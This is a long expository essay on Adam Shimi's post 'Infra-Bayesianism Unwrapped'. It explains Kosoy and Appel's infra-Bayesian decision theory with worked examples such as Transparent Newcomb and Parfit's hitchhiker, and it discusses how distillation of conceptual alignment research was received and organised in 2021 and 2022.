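# Adam Shimi's "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped" and the case for distillation in conceptual alignment research

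## What is infra-Bayesianism, and why did it need explaining?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complex for it to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in August 2020 as a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss their work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Kosoy, a former software engineer, was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She now works at the Technion in Haifa and at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, also works at CORAL.

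In January 2021 another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, published "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped", a long post meant to get readers through the sequence. Shimi went on to run Refine, a 2022 incubator for alignment researchers at the company Conjecture. Alignment researchers call this sort of writing distillation, which means re-explaining existing research so that others can understand and use it. (Machine learning engineers use the same word for training one model on another's outputs. That is a different thing.)

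Kosoy and Appel's theory is an example of conceptual alignment research, which is work on what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it. Shimi (2021) distinguished this from applied research, which tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields to them, in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. People often describe alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that the field has no shared concepts, methods and standards yet. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

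### Realizability

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. As observations come in, probability moves toward the hypotheses that predicted them well. Theorems show that this works. Blackwell and Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem, for example, guarantees that the learner's predictions will come to match what actually happens, as long as the true environment is among the hypotheses and the prior gives it any probability above zero. This assumption is called realizability.

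In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb (2025) uses coin flips to show what can happen when none of a learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and starts out thinking all biases equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of landing heads. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, no hypothesis is true, but the estimate settles at one half, which is tolerable. Now suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the four heads, the learner has seen five heads in seven flips, so it puts probability 2/3 on heads, but the next eight flips are tails. After those, it puts about 0.35 on heads, and the next sixteen flips are heads. The estimate keeps swinging like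 this however much data the learner gets.

Someone could fix the coin example by adding the missing hypothesis, but nobody can do that for the real world. A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must take less computation than the learner itself. But the world contains the learner, and may contain other agents that are even more complex. Kosoy and Appel (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, conclude that realizable settings are usually only toy models. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. All their hypotheses are simple, so they assign this false claim probability one.

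Other agents make the problem worse. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class *H*. But if Bob learns to play well against everything in *H*, his own strategy may fall outside *H*, which would make Alice's assumption false.

One reader of Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the real obstacle. Their example was a learner that only has to decide which of two functions is labelling some graphs. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can find out which is being used by asking for the label of a single graph in which every point is connected to every other. This is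 a fair point about learning in general. The reply in the thread was that such cases are contrived, and that a class of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can learn is extremely unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and the argument for infra-Bayesianism requires only this claim about the universe.

Learning theorists already had an approach to unrealizable problems, called agnostic learning. It assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. There are good results of this kind for simple prediction tasks. But in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and collects rewards, Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic learning usually needs an unmanageable amount of data.

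### A set of distributions instead of one

Infra-Bayesianism asks for less. The agent doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the whole world, only one that captures some regularity in it.

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits come from a biased coin that gives a 1 seven times in ten. The agent knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits, which might come from another coin, a person, or a computation too long for the agent to run. A Bayesian agent needs a probability distribution over the whole sequence, including the odd-numbered bits. Even treating those bits as independent fair coin flips means claiming that about half of them will be 1s.

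The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set, *C*, of probability distributions. It contains every distribution on which each even bit has a 0.7 chance of being 1, whatever the earlier bits were, with no restriction on the odd bits. *C* is a credal set, which means that it is convex (a mixture of any two members is also a member) and closed (it contains its own limits). The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of *C*. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where there are no grounds for choosing a prior.

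Without probabilities over *C*, the agent can't average over its members to decide what to do. It uses maxmin expected utility instead. For each policy π (a plan for what to do after every possible history), it finds the lowest expected utility that any member of *C* gives, and then it picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[U]$$

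Say someone offers the agent a one-dollar bet at even odds that the next even bit will be 1. Every member of *C* gives this bet an expected gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 dollars, so the agent takes it. In the worst case, the same bet on an odd bit is certain to lose the dollar, because some member of *C* makes that bit a 0. The agent refuses that bet because refusing gives zero. Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary, Murphy, who picks the worst member of the set.

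Usually the agent won't know the coin's bias either. Then it has several hypotheses, with one set *C*ᵢ for each bias, and an ordinary prior that gives each set a probability ζᵢ. The value of a policy is

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{P \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[U]$$

So the agent is Bayesian about which set is right and assumes the worst only within each set. This gives it a guarantee that doesn't require realizability in the old sense. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, an advertisement for someone to help explain the theory, adds in the comments that the true environment only has to lie inside one of the sets. If the sets are also learnable, the agent will eventually do as well as one that had assumed the right set from the start. The full theory replaces plain distributions with richer objects called a-measures, so that the agent can revise its beliefs after an observation without abandoning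 the plan it had judged best.

### What was new

Much of this predates 2020. Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. Kosoy and Pathak note that there are also axioms about preferences that imply the maxmin rule. On AXRP, Kosoy recalled having only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when the idea for infra-Bayesianism came up.

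In 2020 Kosoy and Appel counted their rule for updating beliefs after an observation among their innovations. Kosoy later took this back in the comments on Demski's advertisement. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published the correct rule in 1993, in an equivalent form that treated beliefs as orderings of actions and used none of the new formalism. By Kosoy's account, the main novelty is combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, along with some consequences, such as how the theory handles puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's choice.

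This claim is more modest than a new theory of probability, and existing results support it. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that makes *T* successive decisions without knowing which set is the true one. They measure its regret, which is *T* times the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the set, minus the agent's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision approaches zero. For one class of problems, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in a feasible amount of time and whose regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*. They also prove that several slight generalisations of these problems are computationally intractable, so the result's practical reach is still narrow.

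### Why the worst case?

Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter, didn't see anything in the theory that forces worst-case reasoning. He thought best-case reasoning might give the same results, with suitable changes elsewhere. He doubted the obvious justification, risk aversion, because cautious people don't literally plan for the worst possibility and none of the results seemed to depend on risk aversion. Shah suspected that many different rules would work, as long as they avoid averaging within the set.

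Kosoy replied that the worst case is used because it provides a guarantee. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least the minimum over that set. The maximum is only an upper bound, so it guarantees nothing. In the example with the bits, a best-case agent would bet on every odd bit, because some member of *C* makes each of those bets a certain win, but it could lose them all.

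Shah accepted this. But Kosoy also agreed that on Newcomb's problem, the best-known of the prediction puzzles, a best-case agent with the rewards reversed would make the same choice as a worst-case agent. So the reply justifies worst-case reasoning for proving results about learning, but it doesn't show that every attractive feature of the theory depends on such reasoning.

Another reader worried that such an agent would be paralysed, because in the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody chooses policies on that basis. Kosoy answered that the agent has a prior over many sets. One of these sets can cap the probability of a stroke, and if the cap is correct, the agent will learn it. Hypotheses on which the agent is doomed whatever it does also have no effect on its choice of policy, since they add the same amount to the value of every policy.

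Shah raised a harder case, in which the odd bits come from another agent who seems to favour 1s slightly. He asked whether Knightian uncertainty would mean never betting on them, even when a small bet looks sensible. It wouldn't if the prior also included a more specific hypothesis about the odd bits. The agent would then bet on them now and then, and stop if it kept losing. The agent can also benefit if the world turns out better than the worst case Murphy would choose, because Appel and Kosoy show that a low-regret learner's average reward will be comparable to its guaranteed level or better.

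I find these replies mostly convincing, but they put a lot of weight on the choice of sets.

A set that is too loose gives a floor too low to be useful. If the agent knows only that the next position in a chess game will be legal, Murphy can always answer with checkmate. The authors conceded this and left open which kinds of hypotheses are well behaved enough for an agent to learn.

### The 2020 sequence

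The ideas so far need little mathematics, but the sequence needs a lot. Demski lists topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. Even the fairly informal introduction warns of a "math textbook issue", because the concepts are new, build on each other and can't be absorbed in one sitting. Kosoy and Appel offered a group read-through on a Discord server for people who wanted to ask questions.

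Two long technical posts followed, *Basic Inframeasure Theory* and *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*. The first opens with a glossary of several dozen symbols. It assumes that readers know topology and linear algebra, and teaches functional analysis along the way. Its central object is the infradistribution, which plays the part that a probability distribution plays in Bayesian theory. The definition comes only after a series of conditions that a set has to meet, from the trivial (it can't be empty) to the technical. The post doesn't explain the motivation for one of these conditions until a later duality theorem. The update rule, which is the reason for much of the machinery, comes later still. A further post, which Kosoy and Appel describe as a grab-bag of results, requires readers to have read *Basic Inframeasure Theory* first.

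Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to the notes more than once, but still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas with confidence. Several people had told Demski that they "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and Demski was tempted to call this nearly universal. Shimi blamed the theory's complexity and the links to earlier research that the posts mention only briefly or leave implicit. Shimi didn't think a lack of intuition was the problem, since Kosoy and Appel give the intuition behind every idea.

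## How does the post explain the theory?

Shimi wanted to give readers a good enough map to explore Kosoy and Appel's posts without getting lost, not to replace those posts. He suggests reading his own post either quickly, in one go, for the general idea, or slowly, over two hours to a whole afternoon, for every detail. The forum's estimated reading time of 28 minutes fits only the quick reading.

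### Assumptions first, then a map

Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, so Shimi begins with the assumptions that make the theory valuable. He takes three from Kosoy's research agenda. The first is that alignment needs stronger guarantees than experiments can give, because some failures would be impossible to notice or undo. The second is that these guarantees have to come from a mathematical theory, and the third is that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. Shimi reports near-consensus on the first but a lot of disagreement about the second. Most researchers would welcome such theorems, but some doubt that they exist. He expects less resistance to the third, since many of the doubters work on reinforcement learning anyway.

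This is a useful way to start, because a reader who thinks no mathematical theory of alignment is possible can tell within minutes that the rest of the post may not be worth spending an afternoon on.

Shimi next discusses realizability and some earlier attempts to do without it. One is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked out whether they are true. It guarantees that nobody can make unlimited money by betting against those probabilities, whatever the true probabilities are. Kosoy's earlier paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* extended the idea beyond logic. If the world has a property that the learner can compute efficiently, the learner's predictions will come to reflect that property. Shimi points out that these results are about the accuracy of predictions. An agent that acts needs guarantees about expected utility, and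 Kosoy and Appel set out to provide them.

He also warns readers not to miss, as he did at first, that an agent may know the true hypothesis and still be in the unrealizable case, because the hypothesis requires too much computation.

The map lists where each main idea appears in the technical posts, down to the definition or theorem number. Someone looking for the update rule, for instance, can go to Definition 11 of *Basic Inframeasure Theory*.

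### Why beliefs become pairs

Suppose an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions. Shimi gives two reasons why the agent can't handle a new observation just by updating each distribution separately and collecting the results in a new set. This obvious rule discards the information about which distributions predicted the observation well. It also breaks dynamic consistency, the property that an agent's choice after an observation is the one its best advance plan prescribed.

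Shimi explains this in words, but it is easier to see with numbers. The following example is not from the post, although Kosoy and Appel use the same two probabilities. Hypothesis A gives an event a probability of 0.5, and hypothesis B gives it 0.01. The agent gets a utility of 0.8 if the event doesn't occur and *u* if it does, where *u* depends on what the agent does afterward. The event then occurs.

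If the agent updates A and B separately, its expected utility is *u* under both, and this discards the fact that the event was fifty times more likely under A. The agent could instead multiply its expected utility under each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the event, which gives 0.5*u* under A and 0.01*u* under B. But then B is the worst case for every positive *u*, so Murphy always picks the hypothesis that the evidence counts against.

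The scaled numbers leave out what the agent would have received if the event hadn't occurred. Under A this was worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and under B it was worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. Kosoy and Appel keep this as a second number, *b*. Each element of a belief is then a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a scaled probability distribution and *b* is the utility from histories that did not occur. They call such a pair an a-measure. The comparison becomes:

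- A: 0.4 + 0.5*u*
- B: 0.792 + 0.01*u*

A is now the worst case whenever *u* is below 0.8. This makes sense because the event is then bad news and A is the hypothesis that made it likely. The agent would have calculated the same totals before observing anything, so it has no reason to abandon its plan.

The full rule then renormalises both totals. It subtracts 0.4, the guaranteed value when *u* = 0, and divides by 0.402, the amount the guaranteed value rises as *u* goes from 0 to 1. The guaranteed value then runs from 0 to 1, and the worst case is the same as before. The divisor has the same role as the probability of the observation in Bayes' rule. But Kosoy and Appel, in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, advise against treating it as a true probability, because such numbers don't add up as probabilities do.

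Shimi refers readers to Kosoy and Appel's introduction for a case where the separate updates lead to a bad decision. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" has an expected value of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Always naming the side that came up has expected values of 1 and 0.25. So the plan with the best worst case is to say "tails" every time.

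If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates the environments separately is indifferent between the two words, since each earns 0 in one of the environments. An agent that keeps *b* remembers that a tails flip was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Its worst case is 0.25 if it says "heads" and 0.5 if it says "tails", so it says "tails", as planned.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, made dynamic consistency clear to Shimi. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for a promise to pay on arrival. A traveller who always does what is best at the moment won't pay once in the city. The driver, who is good at reading people, can tell and leaves that traveller in the desert.

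In Appel's numerical example, the driver is right 99 times in 100, and the traveller values dying at 0, arriving and paying at 0.4, and arriving and keeping the money at 0.5. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, while not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A traveller who decides afresh in the city compares 0.4 with 0.5 and keeps the money, but one whose beliefs still include the factors 0.99 and 0.01 compares 0.396 with 0.005 and pays.

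Updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before any observations, also recommends paying. Shimi remarks that nobody built the a-measures to reproduce UDT, and that the agreement follows from maximising worst-case expected utility. His remark is fair for the pairs (*m*, *b*), but not for the whole theory, because Kosoy and Appel write in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* that they are trying to replicate UDT. They accept some ugly mathematics to do it.

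Shimi also notes that although the agent can make each decision as it comes up, without fixing every commitment in advance, it still has to calculate *b*, which requires knowing what it would have done in histories that never happened. Kosoy and Appel treat this as a theoretical ideal that real agents don't meet.

### Infradistributions as geometry

Shimi then follows one path through the map, towards decision theory, because it was "the most concrete I could find". The path starts in the third post of the sequence and returns to the second only when the reader needs the definition of an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel put that definition first, as a textbook would.

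The general definition covers infinite sets of outcomes, which is why it needs functional analysis. Shimi admits that he couldn't follow this without "going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages", and that even then he had trouble. His solution is to look only at histories up to some fixed length, so that the number of possible outcomes is finite. A measure is then just a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and a pair (*m*, *b*) is a point in ordinary space with one extra coordinate. If *f* gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, the expectation of *f* over a set *B* of such pairs is

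$$E_B(f)=\min_{(m,b)\in B}\Big(\sum_x m(x)f(x)+b\Big)$$

This is Murphy's choice again. The sum is the expected utility from the histories that are still possible, and *b* is the utility from the rest.

Kosoy and Appel also use sa-measures, pairs in which *m* can be negative in places, as long as *b* is at least as large as the total negative amount. This condition ensures that the pair's value is never negative for any allowed *f*. Shimi says sa-measures are needed more for the mathematics than for the intuition.

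An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets certain conditions, which Shimi explains one at a time. The set must be nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete. Upper-complete means that adding any sa-measure to a member of the set gives another member. The last three conditions add points to the set without changing any expectation, which is the minimum value over the set. For example, a mixture of two members has a value between theirs, so it can't be a new minimum, and adding an sa-measure to a member can't lower its value. Once two sets contain all such points, they are the same set if they give the same expectations.

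The minimal points, which are the ones that upper-completion couldn't have added, must have no negative measure. Normalisation also requires the expectation to be 0 when every outcome is worth 0, and 1 when every outcome is worth 1.

Two technical conditions remain, and the definition requires only the weaker one, that the expectation changes smoothly as *f* changes. The stronger one is that the minimal points lie in a bounded region. Shimi writes that he doesn't know exactly where this condition matters and asks readers to accept it as a simplification. Kosoy and Appel explain that it saves them from having to close the set again after an update. They call it convenient but not essential, so Shimi's advice to move on was sound.

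The finite case also makes it possible to draw a second view of the same object. Suppose there is only one outcome, so that *f* is a single number between 0 and 1. Each pair (*m*, *b*) is then a straight line with slope *m* that starts at height *b*. Take the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are not from the post. Their lines are 2*f* and 1, and the expectation is the lower of the two:

$$h(f)=\min(2f,\,1)$$

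The graph climbs from 0, reaches 1 at *f* = ½, and then stays flat. Taking the lowest of several straight lines at each point always gives a concave curve like this one, which never bends upward. An ordinary probability distribution has only the pair (1, 0) here, so its graph is the straight line *f*.

Conversely, collecting every line that stays on or above *h* between 0 and 1 recovers the whole infradistribution. An equal mixture of the two pairs is (1, 0.5), whose line touches the corner of the graph. The line 2 − *f* also belongs, because it stays above *h* even though it slopes down. The theory allows negative measure so that it can include lines with negative slope like this one.

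Kosoy and Appel prove this duality in general. They point out that it makes infradistributions nearly the same kind of thing as probability distributions, but concave instead of linear. Their post describes the correspondence using hyperplanes in spaces of functions and measures, while Shimi draws lines on a flat plot. He credits Appel with explaining this picture to him in conversation, and thanks both authors for "going above and beyond in answering all my questions" and for commenting on the post.

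### Belief functions and the Nirvana trick

An agent's policy affects which histories can happen, so a belief function takes a policy and returns a set of a-measures over the histories that the policy could produce. Shimi compares it to an ordinary environment, which takes a policy and returns a single probability distribution.

Shimi adds that a well-behaved belief function returns an infradistribution for each policy, and that this point is missing from the original post. The first claim is a little too strong. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Kosoy and Appel normalise the belief function as a whole, because normalising the set for each policy separately would break dynamic consistency. The set for a single policy may therefore fail the normalisation condition.

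In some problems, such as Transparent Newcomb, the environment responds to the agent's policy and not only to its actions. The agent faces two boxes, one of which always holds $1. The other is transparent, and a predictor called Omega puts $100 in it if Omega predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees whether the transparent box is full and then takes either that box or both.

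The Nirvana trick turns this into a set of simpler environments, one for each policy the agent could have. Each has a fixed prediction built in. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it goes to Nirvana, where it gets an infinite reward. Murphy avoids any environment where this might happen, so it has to choose the one whose prediction is right.

Kosoy and Appel introduced this trick in their first post. Shimi leaves it until near the end, because he only understood it properly once he understood what they mean by a causal hypothesis.

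The example agent takes one box if the transparent box is full and both if it is empty. The table shows its expected payoff for each built-in prediction, first when Omega errs 1% of the time and then when it never errs.

| Built-in prediction | Omega errs 1% of the time | Omega never errs |
|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty (correct) | $99.01 | $100 |
| Always one | Infinite | $100 |
| Both if full, one if empty | Infinite | Infinite |
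| Always both | Infinite | $1 |

With the imperfect predictor, Murphy has to accept the correct prediction, so the agent can count on $99.01. An agent that always takes both boxes can count on only $2 on average, because it gets $1 most of the time and $101 on the rare occasions when Omega fills the box by mistake.

The reward has to be very large for this to work. If the built-in prediction is "always both", the agent can prove it wrong only when it sees a full box, which happens one time in a hundred. Nirvana would have to be worth more than $9,802 to deter Murphy. Kosoy and Appel also considered a version in which Nirvana gives the ordinary maximum reward forever. They found it more elegant, but too weak when a wrong prediction is very unlikely to be exposed or would be exposed only far in the future.

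### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

The last column of the table shows when the trick fails. If Omega never errs and the built-in prediction is "always both", the box is certain to be empty. The agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1. If the box had been full, the agent would have taken only that one, but it never sees a full box and so can't prove Omega wrong. Murphy can therefore pick this environment safely, and the agent does no better than one that always takes both.

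Kosoy and Appel call a belief function that meets their basic conditions a hypothesis, and they distinguish three kinds. A causal hypothesis comes from a set of environments that respond only to actions. In a pseudocausal hypothesis, an a-measure that is possible under one policy must also be possible under a second policy if it gives weight only to histories the second policy could produce. In other words, if two policies never visibly differ in some environment, Murphy can't offer it to one and withhold it from the other. An acausal hypothesis doesn't have to meet either requirement.

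Shimi was at first confused that transparent Newcomb with an imperfect predictor is pseudocausal, since the environment clearly depends on what the agent would do. But full and empty boxes both have some chance of appearing, so any two different policies differ in some history with positive weight. The pseudocausal requirement is therefore trivially met.

The problem is acausal when the predictor is perfect, but the post's argument for this is backwards. Shimi writes that the measure on which the box is certainly empty is possible for the policy "one if full, both if empty" and impossible for the policy "always both", because Omega foresees the agent taking both boxes and "thus will make the box full every time". But Omega fills the box only for agents who would leave the $1 behind, so an agent that always takes both finds it empty every time.

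*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives the correct version, in which the history "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is certain under the policy "always both". The policy "one if full, both if empty" would also take both on seeing an empty box, so under the pseudocausal requirement this certainty must be possible for it too. It isn't, because a perfect Omega always fills the box for that agent. The pseudocausal requirement therefore fails, and so does the causal one, since every causal hypothesis without Nirvana would also be pseudocausal. Shimi's conclusion stands, but a reader who tries to check his argument against Omega's rule will get stuck.

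Kosoy and Appel prove that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that removing it gives the original back. Shimi thinks this may be one of the theory's most important philosophical results. It lets someone who finds policy-dependent environments confusing work with ordinary ones instead. For perfect predictors, Kosoy and Appel also treat a contradiction that can't occur as having an infinitesimal chance of occurring, which is enough to deter Murphy. Shimi mentions this only in passing, because the details are subtle. The more recent *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses different machinery for such problems.

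### What Shimi left out

Shimi skips most of the proofs, including the harder half of the duality theorem, and says he isn't sure he understands every result. He also leaves out Kosoy and Appel's *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which came out while he was revising, because it covers advanced results.

The post leaves a bigger gap on learning. Shimi begins with reinforcement learning, but the path he chose ends at puzzles about prediction. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Kosoy and Appel warn that their own treatment of these puzzles is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. Later in the same post, they prove that if any policy can learn a family of hypotheses (eventually doing about as well as if it had known the true one), then so can the best policy for any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight. Shimi doesn't cover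 this result, though it is much closer to the problem he opens with.

Shimi doesn't work through a numerical example of an update either. A reader of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* had asked for one, suggesting the position of a train on a track. The reply explained that the new rule isn't the same as updating every distribution in a set, but gave no calculation.

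## How was the post received, and did the theory become easier to learn?

Shimi published "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped" on 20 January 2021. It has 27 points on the Alignment Forum and 61 on LessWrong, a larger forum that carries the same posts, but no comments on either, so there is very little record of what readers thought of it.

On LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, which lists posts on the subject, Kosoy and Appel's introduction has 111 points and 62 comments, while *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, where Shimi's path begins, has 22 points and 7 comments. Shimi's post scored nearly three times as high as the one it mainly explains, but nobody discussed it. An upvote takes one click and may only mean that the reader is glad an explanation exists. The lack of discussion is more informative, because in almost five years no one commented that the argument about the perfect predictor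 in Transparent Newcomb is backwards, which a reader checking each step would probably have noticed.

Thomas Larsen (2022) names Shimi's post as a source for his own explanation, *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, which is the clearest sign that someone used the post.

Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter shows how hard the sequence was even for an experienced researcher. Shah had "finally understood this sequence enough to write a summary about it" thanks to an interview with Kosoy on AXRP, which Filan (2021) released seven weeks after Shimi's post. The summary doesn't mention Shimi. Even then, Shah admitted to not understanding the theory very well, and Kosoy had to correct the summary's account of what was new in the theory. Another reader later said the interview was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on.

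### What readers asked for

Fourteen months after Shimi's post appeared, Demski advertised for someone to explain the theory. The job was to write new explanations from the ground up and help with a textbook and an exercise sheet. Applicants had to understand the mathematics fully, edit well and have good judgement about how to present it.

In the comments, one reader said they had given up after four posts of the sequence, looked for videos on inframeasure theory and found none, and still didn't know "what an inframeasure actually is in words". Demski replied that an infradistribution is mostly a set of probability distributions with a good update rule. Demski had forgotten why an agent can't just update every distribution in the set, writing "[reasons i am forgetting]", and Kosoy supplied the reason, which is dynamic consistency.

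Shimi had explained exactly this in January 2021. Demski cared a lot about the theory and had studied the sequence carefully, but still couldn't recall the explanation when the point came up. This suggests that people lacked practice with the ideas as well as good explanations.

Other readers wanted a list of frequently asked questions, a recorded talk, or a piece made up entirely of examples. One with a mathematics background said it wasn't clear that the theory was worth the time to learn without already knowing what it was about. Another asked for a self-contained article of five to fifteen pages, between the full sequence and the informal accounts, which the reader listed as Kosoy and Appel's introduction, the podcast and Shah's summary. Shimi's post also falls between the two, so this reader either hadn't heard of it or didn't think it met the need.

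The complaints in this thread show that the theory was still hard to learn after the post came out. Nobody mentions the post by name, so we can't treat them as judgments of it. Some of these readers may have read it and still struggled, or they may never have come across it.

### Call For Distillers

Twelve days after Demski's advertisement, John Wentworth made a similar complaint about the whole field in *Call For Distillers* (2022). Wentworth wrote that many technical alignment researchers explain their results badly, and that those who explain them well need a lot of time. Wentworth had recently spent about two months turning some rough mathematics on abstraction into a post, but wasn't very happy with the explanation and still hadn't written a good account of why the result was interesting.

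Wentworth described two kinds of distiller job. An independent distiller picks published research and explains it without joining the people who did it. The explanation should give the motivation and intended uses, add new examples, and identify the argument's central intuition. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see the work, and a good example can speed up the research. Mark Xu had done this with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

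Both jobs require someone who can invent examples while reading or discussing mathematics, find the story behind a proof, and tell it clearly. The distiller should also do most of the work of closing the gap between the researcher and the reader, so that neither of them has to. An adjunct also has to write quickly, without too much perfectionism. Wentworth expected the main obstacle for independent distillers to be finding new examples and the central story, and for adjuncts to be finding someone to work with.

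By these standards, Shimi was an independent distiller with unusually good access to the theory's authors. His post explains the motivation and earlier research well but has few new examples.

Some commenters doubted that distillation is separate from research. One pointed out that researchers also start out confused by something they have read, and that trying to explain a result can reveal that it is wrong, which is original research. Another thought the idea suited mathematics better than conceptual alignment research, where progress comes slowly from arguments, replies and clarifications spread over many posts and papers. This makes research and explanation hard to separate.

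The call had a lot of support anyway. Within three weeks, organisers opened a distillation contest for students. Others announced a Distillation for Alignment Practicum in August 2022, and SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, made distillation part of its activities.

A reader who later reviewed *Call For Distillers* thought that some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer thought it reasonable for people to write up a subject as a way to learn it, but most of them weren't skilled yet, so the good distillations became harder to find. The reviewer also noted that Wentworth had asked for distillers rather than distillations, and a contest can produce plenty of write-ups without producing anyone who specialises in them.

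### The explanations of 2022

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (Jan, 2022) uses pictures and high-school mathematics. In its example, someone looking for a phone in a dark room has two rival beliefs about where it is, and sees a red light blinking. If utility in the cases that the light has made unlikely is given no weight, each belief updates roughly as it would under Bayes' theorem. If that utility is given full weight, the belief that predicted the light badly ends up with a much larger mass. Jan interprets this as extreme caution, in which the searcher never discards the alternative hypothesis.

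That seems to be the wrong way round. Take the earlier example in which hypothesis A gave an event a probability of 0.5 and hypothesis B gave it 0.01, and suppose the agent would have received a utility of 1 if the event hadn't occurred. When it does occur and is worth *u*, the totals are:

- A: 0.5 + 0.5*u*
- B: 0.99 + 0.01*u*

B's total is larger because most of it comes from histories that did not occur. Murphy therefore picks A whenever *u* is below 1, and B does not affect the decision. As the earlier example showed, the bad predictor determines the decision when the other histories contribute no value.

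Jan was open about the post's limits and admitted reading Kosoy and Appel's motivation for these objects at least twice without understanding even the first part. The reviewer had this kind of distillation in mind, one written by someone still learning.

Larsen's post came out later the same month, for people who didn't want to start with the mathematics. It begins with a world of two bits. The agent gives some probability to (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), but none to (1,1). If the world is (1,1) and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0. Larsen then describes someone playing Minecraft, who is outside the game and doesn't have to model themselves. But the game's world is still too large for anyone to hold a probability distribution over all its states. This example separates the agent being part of the world from the world being too complex, two obstacles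 that Shimi discusses together.

Unlike Shimi, Larsen got questions. One reader said that infradistributions now felt "really intuitive". Another asked whether the agent would do crazy things if its set contained every possible environment. Larsen explained that in the Newcomb example the set has one environment for each policy, but conceded that the general framework is "genuinely very complicated".

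A third reader suspected that the Nirvana trick was just evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Larsen agreed that the two give the same answer on Newcomb's problem but said they differ on counterfactual mugging. In that problem, Omega flips a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays a larger sum to anyone who would have paid on tails. An evidential agent that has seen tails refuses to pay, while an infra-Bayesian agent pays because that was the best plan it could have made before the flip.

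Someone also disputed Larsen's claim that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself because this would lead to an infinite regress. Programs called quines contain complete descriptions of themselves, and an agent could store the rest of the world too if the likely worlds compress well enough. This is a good objection to the argument that a complete model would be too large, but it doesn't answer the argument about computation, because an agent can't use a stored description to make predictions if it lacks the computing power to run it.

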